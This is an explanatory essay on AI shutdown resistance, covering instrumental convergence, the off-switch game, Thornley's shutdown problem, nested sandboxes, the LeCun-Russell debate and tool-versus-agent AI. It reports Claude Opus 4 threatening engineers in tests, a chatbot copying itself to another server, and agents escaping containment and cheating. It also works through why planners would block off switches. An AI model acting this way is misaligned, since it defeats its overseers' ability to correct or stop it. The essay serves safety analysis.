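This finding and that of Turner and colleagues can both be right. Suppose Sia has ten possible plans, and one begins with shutting down while the other nine begin with staying on. If we know nothing about Sia's desires, either plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one. But there is a nine in ten chance that the best of all ten begins with staying on. Gallow accepts part of this, finding that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave it more choices later. But Sia would also be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, and the two biases can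 conflict. Staying on might give Sia more options, while shutting down would have a more predictable result. In reply to a comment on a draft, Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

Gallow's argument is most useful against claims about an AI whose goals are completely unknown. A delivery company knows much of what its van is supposed to do, so it can work out the incentive without averaging over all possible desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence instead of a distribution over goals. It concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction without the size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

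Other philosophers question more basic parts of the reasoning. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument depends on an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the parcel example, promoting the goal means raising the expected number of deliveries, but an agent need not rank its options that way. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the van may have less reason to resist a change to its goal. It would still have a reason to prevent an ordinary shutdown, because that reason depends only on the goal it has when it chooses.

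### Systems that are not perfect planners

The theorems describe optimal agents, but training a modern AI system rarely produces an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

Omohundro expected advanced AIs to become more like ideal planners over time. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste its resources travelling in circles. Competitors could exploit such inconsistencies, and an AI able to improve itself would have a reason to remove them. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments that such pressure must turn agents into consistent maximisers.

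Even an imperfect planner can resist being switched off, because it only has to notice that it could block the switch and rank that option higher. If the van's planner underestimated both scores by half a parcel, it would compare 8.3 with 9.0 and still block the switch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that exact maximisation is impossible in any realistic environment, but they expect that a powerful system that comes close would seize resources if it could work out how.

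Trained systems may also pursue several things at once. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence arguments assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas people have no single utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent's goals may include respect for human preferences, which could outweigh whatever it would gain by staying on. Someone worried about catastrophe must make the stronger claim that agents would resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to disaster. But a disaster would defeat many of the goals an agent might have, such as delivering parcels, which requires living customers.

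These are reasonable criticisms of the claim that almost any goal would lead a system to resist being switched off. But a second goal prevents resistance only if it has enough weight. If the van's planner lost only half a point, instead of two, for blocking the switch, blocking would score 9.0 and not blocking 8.8, so it would still block the switch.

Thorstad also examines a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár on how trained agents might behave in unfamiliar situations. Krakovna and Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that works well in the states it visited during training. Suppose the agent then reaches a new state where it could shut down or go on to many other new states. Staying on will score higher than shutting down under most of the reward functions it might have learned, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards.

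Thorstad finds it implausible that all compatible reward functions are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they know what stealing is. Similarly, an AI that has learned to respect shutdown requests might respect them in a new situation. This objection is strong, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has seldom encountered such requests, and Thorstad agrees that developers might improve safety by including more of them in training.

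Some evidence suggests that training can produce unintended self-protective behaviour. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites an experiment with game-playing agents trained with a reward for curiosity. The agents avoided dying even when death only sent them back to the start, because the start was too familiar to earn them much reward. Dying in a game is very different from a real shutdown, which later experiments with language models have tested more directly.

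### The off-switch game

A planner can also have a reason to leave its switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a game in which a robot tries to do what a person wants without being certain what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and give the person a chance to switch it off before it acts.

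Suppose the robot is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts immediately, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the robot switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and the person always judges correctly, the person will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by leaving the switch working, because the person may have information that the robot lacks.

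Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

If the person is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8, compared with 4 for acting immediately. If the person is wrong more than one time in three, waiting is worth less than 4, and the robot should ignore the person.

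The robot also has less reason to wait when it is more confident that the action is good. If it is 95% sure, acting immediately is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, where *e* is the person's error rate, so it should stop waiting once *e* exceeds about 9.5%. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even if the person is never wrong. Yudkowsky had noted a similar problem in 2001, that an AI learns little from programmers' comments once it can predict them.

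The game also assumes that the robot's score measures what the person wants. The parcel van's planner scores only deliveries, so a manager's wish to stop it gives it no reason to stop, even if the manager's judgement is good. Conitzer adds that people must be able to judge when an AI should shut down and be willing to shut it down. They may be tempted to leave a dangerous system running because it is useful to them.

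### Thornley's shutdown problem

As Thorstad explains, the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A calculator easily meets the first two conditions, but it has no goals, so the third does not apply.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody will press an agent's shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent could lower this chance to 1% by interfering, or raise it to 100% by pressing the button itself. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to keep it from being pressed. An agent that prefers what it expects after the button is pressed will reliably try to get it pressed.

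A designer could try to make the agent exactly indifferent between shutting down and staying on by giving it extra points for a shutdown. The van's planner could receive six extra points if it were shut down after four parcels, so that either outcome scored 10. But if the traffic cleared and it could deliver 11 parcels by staying on, it would again score higher by avoiding shutdown.

Most of Thornley's assumptions are standard in decision theory, such as that the agent's preferences aren't circular. Thorstad focuses on a less familiar one, that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. An agent that respected people's wishes would care if somebody had asked it to shut down. The request would also be evidence that carrying on might lead to something terrible, so the agent might come to prefer shutting down. Thorstad gives the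 example of a pet dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. The dog sometimes disobeys, Thorstad admits, but it won't attack its owner.

Dogs show that a creature with its own goals can accept correction, but breeding and training have made them care about what their owners say. The dispute is about whether developers can do the same for an AI. Thornley's theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain assumptions, the lack of a built-in wish to survive is not enough to make it neutral about its shutdown button. The theorem does not show that developers will fail.

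Another approach is to give the agent no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. Thornley calls this *POST*, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A POST van would prefer four parcels to 3.5 on a short day, and ten to 9.5 on a long day, but have no preference between a short day and a long one. Since blocking the switch means delivering half a parcel less on either kind of day, the van never has a reason to do it.

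Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to behave this way in 2026. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could make the game last longer by pressing a button. The researchers measured each agent's neutrality between the possible lengths *l* with the formula

neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*).

With two possible game lengths, an agent that chooses each equally often scores 1, one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The researchers also compared the number of coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures.

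Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Given a free choice between four parcels on a short day and ten on a long one, an ordinary planner would choose ten, while a neutral one would choose each half the time and average seven. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would rather have kept the money whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. The comparison is fair, but the designers want the agent to ignore a similar fact, because an AI that does not count extra running time as a benefit has no reason to fight for it. Whether this is worth the loss of performance depends on how likely the AI would otherwise be to resist shutdown.

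### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down. This deliberately breaks Thornley's rule that the agent should not try to cause its own shutdown. An AI with this goal would be useless if it could easily reach its shutdown button, so its makers would put the button out of reach and give the AI a reason to work. They could promise to shut it down if it completed a task, or give it a secondary goal of helping people if it couldn't shut itself down.

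Conitzer develops the idea using two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner sandbox, and the shutdown button is just outside it. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but make the inner one weak enough for an AI to escape if it gains a dangerous ability. For example, if they worried that the AI could gain unrestricted access to the web, they could create a website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. If they worried about manipulation, they could provide puzzles about what people believe and want, and open the inner sandbox to any AI that solved them.

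Conitzer offers an informal proof that this would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI. It relies on four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

- A lower level of ability is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI that has reached this lower level but is not yet dangerous, before they try anything stronger.
- That AI will escape and press the button immediately.
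- The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

Suppose ability lies on a single scale, and an AI can escape and reach its shutdown button at 60 but becomes dangerous at 80. If developers test AIs at 50, 70 and 90, the one at 70 will shut itself down and they will never build the one at 90. If they go straight from 50 to 90, the first AI that can reach its button will already be dangerous. Real abilities also don't lie on a single scale, so developers would have to think of every dangerous ability in advance and provide a way out for each one.

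The third assumption could fail in several ways. An AI trying to guarantee its own shutdown might blow up the world, or create other AIs to check that it stays off. An AI that had learned in training to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had achieved its secondary goal, changing the world drastically in the process. Even a successful shutdown could cause harm if people depended on the system.

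Conitzer also doubts that developers would stop after the AI shut itself down. They built it to do a job, and the easiest way to get that job done would be to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on. If they did this often enough, they could end up with an AI that was dangerous to people but still unable to reach its own off switch.

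## Do survival drives come only from evolution?

Animals evolved to avoid death because those that avoided it left more descendants. Machines have no such history, so many scientists see no reason why an AI would care whether it keeps running. This argument is the strongest modern defence of the calculator analogy, because it explains why calculators don't resist being switched off and predicts that far more intelligent machines won't either.

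### Intelligence without a will

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks of intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, with the goal coming from somewhere else. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". Poley had similarly told the Extropians that intelligence is not motivation. Pinker argued that tyrants want power because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and that people who expect the same of AI are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto it. He expected engineers to build in safeguards with the common sense they apply to table saws and cars, and asked why an AI would want to disable those safeguards.

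The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate others. They argued that evolution gave animals intelligence and a survival instinct together, whereas in AI the two are "decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They pointed out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

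Elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate, but they don't show whether it requires a drive to survive, since an elephant with no interest in rank still tries to stay alive.

Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, relied less on evolution in his argument. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that deep learning could teach a machine to recognise a cat but did not give it "intent" or any overarching "wants". He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot. It cleans on a schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt rattling in its suction system. Yet it does not know that people or houses exist. Brooks thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30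 years.

His argument depends on what machines could do in 2014. He wrote that a malevolent AI would need to understand the world and people, and to have hands or other tools. Today's software agents have tools and know a lot about people, so this part of his argument is now less reassuring.

*Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014) reports that Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain's cortex to build intelligent machines, told an audience that AI was not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate was. This fits the argument from evolution. If machines copied themselves with small variations, natural selection could give them survival drives, as it did with animals.

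The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known recent comparison between AI and an appliance. In an essay covered by AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", because AI had not been prepared by billions of years of evolution to fight for survival. He also wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

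Andreessen's claim is stronger than Pinker's, and the two don't fit together well. In his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker explained purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state. A machine can have a purpose in this sense without being alive. He argued that a machine's goals need not resemble ours, which leaves open whether it would protect itself to achieve them.

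### The 2019 exchange

LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, where other researchers challenged it. *LessWrong*, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, has a copy of the thread titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that an AI told to make money on the stock market would resist shutdown because it could not make money while off.

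Stuart Russell then described a toy Markov decision process in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy includes pressing the button. Russell emphasised that the robot has no hatred, emotions or survival instinct. His conclusion holds however small the chance of shutdown is, provided that pressing the button carries no penalty for the robot. In the delivery van example, blocking the switch did carry a penalty.

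LeCun gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add to the objective when unexpected bad behaviour appeared.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
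5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

In these replies, LeCun did not deny that Russell's robot would protect itself, and the last two are about how to defeat a machine that does. In the article, he and Zador had argued that AI would lack a survival instinct because it had not evolved. In the thread, he argued instead that people would design machines well and correct their mistakes. The calculator analogy implies that AI is safe as long as nobody gives it dangerous goals, but LeCun's argument in the thread depends on engineers adding safeguards.

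Zador questioned whether killing people would be the coffee robot's best plan, since they might retaliate or build armed robots to protect themselves. He added that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers were also trying to prevent robots that nobody could switch off. Zador's objection is a good argument against the claim that a coffee robot would probably kill people, but a robot that shields its off switch is clearly resisting shutdown.

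LeCun compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi similarly asked why people would build machines that didn't share their values. Russell replied that they did so "all the time", citing social media systems that select whatever gets the most clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this showed that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun said it showed that the company had noticed the problem and fixed it.

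The Facebook example supports LeCun's argument only for systems that don't interfere with corrections. Facebook's ranking software had no way to stop engineers from changing its objective. A system that plans ahead and predicts such a change could have a reason to prevent it, like the AI whose goal is to keep painting cars green. LeCun argued that controlling machines would be easier than controlling people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, but this assumes the machine won't interfere.

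LeCun also argued that almost no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Developers trained a system in advance to meet an objective, and it then carried out its task without using the objective again, so it could not invent new ways to achieve that objective. He said nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent such ways outside games and simple simulations.

Near the end, LeCun said he thought the two sides agreed that people cannot predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought both sides also agreed that people should have an easy way to train the machine through ordinary interaction. He thought they disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could change.

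Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing such problems, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that as systems became more powerful, they would get better at exploiting badly chosen objectives, each mistake would do more harm, and people would have less time to react. LeCun's examples of successful correction, such as early jets and cars, are technologies whose engineers could try again after failures.

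*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* concludes that the people in the thread did not significantly change their minds.

### Fear of death and reasons to stay on

People use the argument from evolution to conclude that an AI need not fear death, and that it will therefore not act to stay switched on. Nearly everyone in the dispute, including Russell, accepts the first conclusion. The second doesn't follow if staying on helps the AI with its task, as it helps the delivery van.

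Even people who are worried about AI can easily confuse the two conclusions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) recounts a story told by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about a chatbot that tried to copy itself to another server. The chatbot had instructions to pursue its goal at all costs and information about how it might copy itself. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But when the magazine's writer asked whether the Claude chatbot had a survival instinct, Hinton gave the instrumental argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would derive the goal of surviving from the goals people gave it. Such an agent would not want to survive "like we do", because most people want to live even when they have no task to finish.

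The argument from evolution still has some force, because an evolved fear of death applies in almost every situation, whereas a machine's instrumental reason to stay on lasts only while its task requires it to run. LeCun argued in 2019 that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do. That may often be true of animals, which mostly don't plan far ahead, but it need not be true of an AI that plans ahead for a long task.

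### What they say now

LeCun has not changed his position. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about AI wiping people out. In the same interview, he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Better sandboxes would certainly help, but a leak doesn't explain why an agent used the opening, when a calculator left in an unlocked room would not leave.

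On 12 October 2026, LeCun said in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not clever enough to control humanity. He argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. The Korean news site iNews24 reported these remarks (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). LeCun also called for a new kind of AI that would understand its surroundings, predict what to do next and let robots do things nobody had trained them to do. Such a machine would be much closer to Russell's coffee robot than the systems of 2019 were. If LeCun and others succeed in building it, his argument that AI is not autonomous will no longer apply, and he will have to rely on safeguards.

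In 2019, Bengio had some hope that machines could learn good values. His September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. None of this requires a survival instinct, but this behaviour is hard to reconcile with the assumption that an AI pursues only the goals people choose for it.

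*Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) is a recent defense of the argument from evolution. It argues that real AIs have no fear like that of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it.

Andreessen also remains optimistic. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), a conversation published in May, he and Rogan discuss AI as a way to extend people's own thinking. But he has also said that an AI model blackmailed people in tests because it had learned from writing about AI doom. If so, the toaster comparison is misleading, because the model, unlike a toaster, learned its behavior from text.

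### Learning from human text

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. The writers had evolved survival instincts, and some wrote stories like HAL's. A model could therefore learn self-protective behaviour without having evolved and without anyone choosing to build it in.

In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, later blamed this behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Euronews (2026) reported.

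Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in such a story. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, which did not prepare it to act as an agent. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had moved further from the character its safety training had given it.

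The researchers then trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though they were not about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

These results show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, but they don't prove that science fiction caused the original behaviour. Good stories might counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else. A better test is to train models from scratch on different text and compare them, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*.

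Researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text with most discussion of AI removed, including references to villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents. One model's documents described AIs behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

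The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between a good action and a harmful one. The harmful action would help an AI pursue many different goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written artificial documents about situations like those in the article-based scenarios, but none for the textbook-based ones.

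| Text used in pretraining | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made harmful choices less common, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have an effect. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. Adding bad examples made little difference, and none in the textbook scenarios.

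Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When they then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still made the harmful choice 34% of the time in the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the one whose training had included documents about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the effect of such documents is more complicated than imitation.

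The figures cover deception and power-seeking as well as self-preservation, so they are not rates of shutdown resistance. The models were also small and only chose between written answers. Picking at random would produce harmful choices 50% of the time, so some of those in the table may reflect confusion rather than a tendency toward self-preservation.

Even so, the experiment weakens step 3 of the analogy, the claim that an AI wants only what its makers give it. Developers choose the training text but not every habit a model learns from it.

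If a model resists shutdown because it is imitating a character, developers may be able to teach it to imitate a better one. That would not remove any instrumental reason to stay on. A system that plans could work out that being shut down might prevent it from achieving its goal, even if it had never read about fictional AIs like HAL.

### Selection by reward

After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. This is closer to natural selection than imitation is, although developers decide what counts as success.

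Suppose an agent earns one point for each task it finishes, and somebody interrupts one task in five. An agent that always stops when interrupted averages 0.8 points per task. One that evades every interruption and finishes anyway averages 1, so training would favour evasion even though nobody gave points for survival. If the developers took away two points for each evasion, the evasive agent would average

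0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 2) = 0.6,

and training would favour stopping. This works only if the developers notice the evasions. The game-playing agents that learned to avoid dying because it bored them, in the experiment that Conitzer cites, are a real example of a self-protective habit that came from a reward for something else.

Defenders of the argument from evolution can reply that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, a question *The Selfish Machine* examines. The difference matters because breeders can select for obedience, while natural selection favours whatever survives. AI developers also have an advantage over dog breeders, who started with wolves that already had a strong drive to survive. But breeders can also get traits they didn't select for, as when people bred dogs for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

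Kutasov and colleagues concluded that reward was not the main reason Claude learned to blackmail people. Misbehaviour in their tests continued to fall during reinforcement learning, even in the models that had not received the extra documents and stories. This supports the view that training for success need not create a survival drive. But the evidence covers only one company's training methods, and a developer who rewarded agents only for finishing long tasks might get a different result.

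## Can a system be highly capable without goals of its own?

A planner with an unfinished task has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. A defender of the calculator analogy can reply that an AI needs no task of its own. It could be an *oracle*, which only answers questions, or a tool that recommends plans for people to carry out.

Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for a liver disease. A chemist using a predictor types in a molecule and gets back the probability that it would help patients. A planner scores a million molecules and displays the best one, with instructions for making and testing it. An agent does the same scoring, then orders the chemicals, runs the laboratory's robots and changes its plan as results come in. All three could contain the same model of chemistry, but the planner and the agent use its predictions to make choices that the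 predictor leaves to the chemist.

### "It would just answer questions"

People who propose an oracle often say it would need no goals, but Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". Wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, so something has to steer the machine towards useful information and calculations. He compared this to a person who is asked the time, glances at a watch and says "7:30". The person wanted to answer, and had learned as an infant how to turn their head, even though answering doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

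The laboratory's predictor would also need some way to decide to spend more computing time on a molecule's shape than on its colour. But a criterion for directing computation need not cover anything outside the computer, just as Deep Blue's covered only the chessboard.

Yudkowsky also considered a proposal to give the oracle infinite negative utility for affecting the world in any way except through its answers. Any running computer would have such effects, because even a spinning hard disk slightly moves things outside the room. Every option would therefore score minus infinity, and the oracle would have no basis for choosing among them. A finite penalty would avoid this, but designers would still have to decide which effects count. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody could build an oracle, but thought that specifying "only answers questions" precisely enough was itself a hard problem in Friendly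 AI.

### Google Maps as a model for general AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool-like AI. He worked it out in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute. They published their call and the next six weeks of emails in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

Karnofsky started from arithmetic. Once people knew how to make computers do it, computers surpassed them almost overnight, without ever rewriting their own code. He thought the same could happen with prediction if researchers understood how people turn data into forecasts and ran that method on better hardware. He sketched a program that would work as follows:

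1. Work out from the user's request how to score outcomes.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action from a fixed set of data, and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action and its likely consequences.

In May 2012 Karnofsky included the argument in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a long critique of the organisation. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one, and lets the user ask for another. Karnofsky wrote that it has no utility that it seeks to maximise, and therefore no reason to trick anyone. An agent would follow the same steps, except that at the end it would carry out the action instead of reporting it. He thought nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be made to, so he expected general AI to work that way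 too.

In the drug example, the planner and the agent both select by outcome at step 3. Karnofsky could still say that the planner has no goal of its own, because it ranks actions the laboratory might take, never its own. Switching it off during a search would lose the search, but nothing in the program compares being on with being off.

Tallinn's doubts were mainly about step 2. He asked what would prevent harmful side effects if someone gave the program an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). A powerful system might take over more and more computers to answer it. Karnofsky replied that prediction was a calculation on digital inputs, and he could not see how it would interfere with the world. Karnofsky was right about a program with fixed data and hardware, which would run for a long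 time or give up, but Tallinn's worry applies to a system that can choose how to get its answer.

Tallinn also pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the best action and carrying it out. His example was a program that queries the tool for what data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The laboratory could do something similar with a short script that queries its predictor about each molecule, orders the most promising one, enters the test results and repeats. The predictor would be unchanged, but the predictor and the script together would be an agent. Karnofsky thought such an extension was "Probably though not definitely" trivial. He worried more about people deliberately using the tool to gain power.

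Near the end of their exchange, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as at least 99% sure that the first general AI would be this kind of tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but was close enough for their purposes. To be 99% sure of all three together, he would have to be about 99.7% sure of each, assuming the others held. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%. By then, Karnofsky thought they disagreed more about philosophy and how people would use AI than about computer science.

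### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* begins with the mathematics of search. Karnofsky's sketch checks every possible action, but a good route planner doesn't check every route. It could use A* search, which estimates the remaining distance to decide which roads to explore first. Faster versions return a route that is close to the best. The result therefore depends on the search method as well as on how routes are scored.

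This matters much more in drug design. By a common estimate, there are about 10^60 possible drug-like molecules. At a billion molecules a second, a program would need about 10^51 seconds to score them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The planner needs shortcuts, and the chemists would need to know which kinds of molecule those shortcuts tend to favour.

Yudkowsky's second concern was that people might not be able to check the planner's report. If somebody asks Deep Blue why it chose a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A planner might similarly recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, when nobody can check how the protein will fold. Software has since become very good at predicting how proteins fold. Laboratories can also make a protein and test it, so people can check some plans without understanding them, though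 testing helps less when the harm takes twenty years to appear.

If the software must produce plans that people can understand, it needs a way to score understanding, perhaps by how closely the user's beliefs match the facts. It would then be choosing explanations by their effects on a person, which Google Maps does not do.

Yudkowsky also disputed that software usually makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots and high-speed trading programs operate, all without waiting for approval. Software that gives advice is just the part people see. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about the reference class, meaning the existing programs used to predict what general AI will be like. Karnofsky's examples show that useful tools are possible, but Yudkowsky's weaken the claim that tools are the default. Neither list includes a general AI, and commercial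 pressure could also favour agents.

### The superintelligent calculator

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that they will soon die and nothing can prevent it, so it gives that answer. The disease is then gone at no cost, which the machine scores as a success.

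One commenter compared a highly capable system without goals of its own to a calculator, which returns 4 for 2 + 2 even if the answer will drive the user to suicide. A superintelligent calculator could answer harder questions but would still care only about what it had been programmed to care about. The commenter meant the comparison as a warning, though people usually make it to reassure others. A machine that doesn't care whether it is switched off may also not care what its answers do to people.

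Someone objected that the machine's answer was wrong by its own standard, because it told the patient that the disease would not go away and then counted the disease as gone. Someone replied that its builders might have asked only for answers that were technically correct and required few resources to act on, and that the prediction of death would come true because the machine had made it. Another defender of tools argued that a tool would normally work out its answer first and decide separately how to present it, so somebody would have to program it specially to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

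That defence works for an ordinary calculator, which doesn't compare how people would react to "4" and "5". The machine in the example must predict the patient's reaction and use that prediction to choose what to say, so indifference alone is not enough to produce the disaster.

### Advice that changes the reader's mind

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought tools would often end up selecting advice by its effects. In *Tools versus agents*, he points out that an efficient plan for a large task would be a long list of steps, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician. People would have to rely on the software's summary of the plan, so the criteria for a good summary would matter as much as an agent's goal. If a summary counted as good whenever people later agreed with it, the software could recommend a plan that changed people's minds until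 they agreed. People also could not choose the best criteria by comparing sample summaries, because they would not know what plans the summaries described.

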